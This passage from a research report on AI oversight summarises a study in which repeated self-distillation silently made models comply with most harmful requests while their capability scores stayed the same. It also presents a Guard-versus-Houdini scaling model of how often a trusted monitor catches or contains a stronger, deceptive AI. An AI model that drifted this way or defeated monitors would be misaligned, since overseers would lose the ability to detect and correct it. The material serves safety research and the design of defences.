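Small changes can also add up over repeated rounds of training. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests, which the models at first refused or answered safely. In each round, the model acting as teacher saw a short cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student learned to give the same answers without the cue. The share of other harmful requests that the models complied with rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B. A cue telling the model not to help did not have this effect. The models did as well as before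 on mathematics and instruction following, so tests of ability would have missed the change.

This is strong evidence that harmless-looking rounds can produce a harmful model, but not that a chain of successors would behave the same way. The same model was both teacher and student, the training prompts were few and narrow, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the point in training where misalignment was greatest. Harmless prompts chosen for their effect on the model caused the problem, but randomly generated ones did not.

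Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide this kind of drift. Suppose a developer accepts any successor whose refusal rate on harmful requests is at most two percentage points below its predecessor's. After ten successors, the rate could have fallen by 20 points. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures drift from the original model. This comparison makes sense only for behaviour that should stay the same, since a successor should differ from the original in ability. Keeping some human-written data in the training set may also limit drift, as it can limit model collapse.

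### How success depends on the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often a chain would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, the trusted model, and a *Houdini*, a usually stronger model that tries to defeat it. Each has an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use, and the Guard wins with probability

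$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are their ratings at that particular game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves it with 9%. A model's rating at a game depends on its general ability, for which Engels and colleagues use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all. Above that, its rating rises roughly in a straight line until further ability makes no difference.

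A chain divides the gap in general ability into $n$ equal steps. The Guard must win every step, so the chance of success is the product of its chances of winning each one. More steps make each one easier but add opportunities to fail. The table applies their formula to a general gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to both players' ratings. Each row assumes a different lead for the Guard over a Houdini of equal general ability.

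| Guard's lead at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

Dividing the gap helps here only when the game favours the Guard, and even then the benefit is modest.

Engels and colleagues measured the ratings in four games and calculated the chance of success across a 400-point rating gap with the best number of steps. It was 51.7% for a judge deciding which of two debaters is right, 13.5% for players identifying a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a reviewer finding a hidden flaw in a program, and 9.4% for a monitor containing an AI in a role-played scenario. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate result is less encouraging than it looks. The chances were generally lower for larger gaps.

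These percentages are poor forecasts for annotation. The Houdinis were instructed to deceive, whereas an annotator that makes unintentional mistakes should be easier to catch. On the other hand, an annotator produces millions of items, while the Guard played one short game at a time. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent, which is false if they share errors.

The comparison at equal ability is more useful because a developer can make it before building a chain. One model can plant faults in a sample of annotations while another of about the same ability looks for them. If the second model misses most of the faults, adding intermediate models to the chain is unlikely to help.
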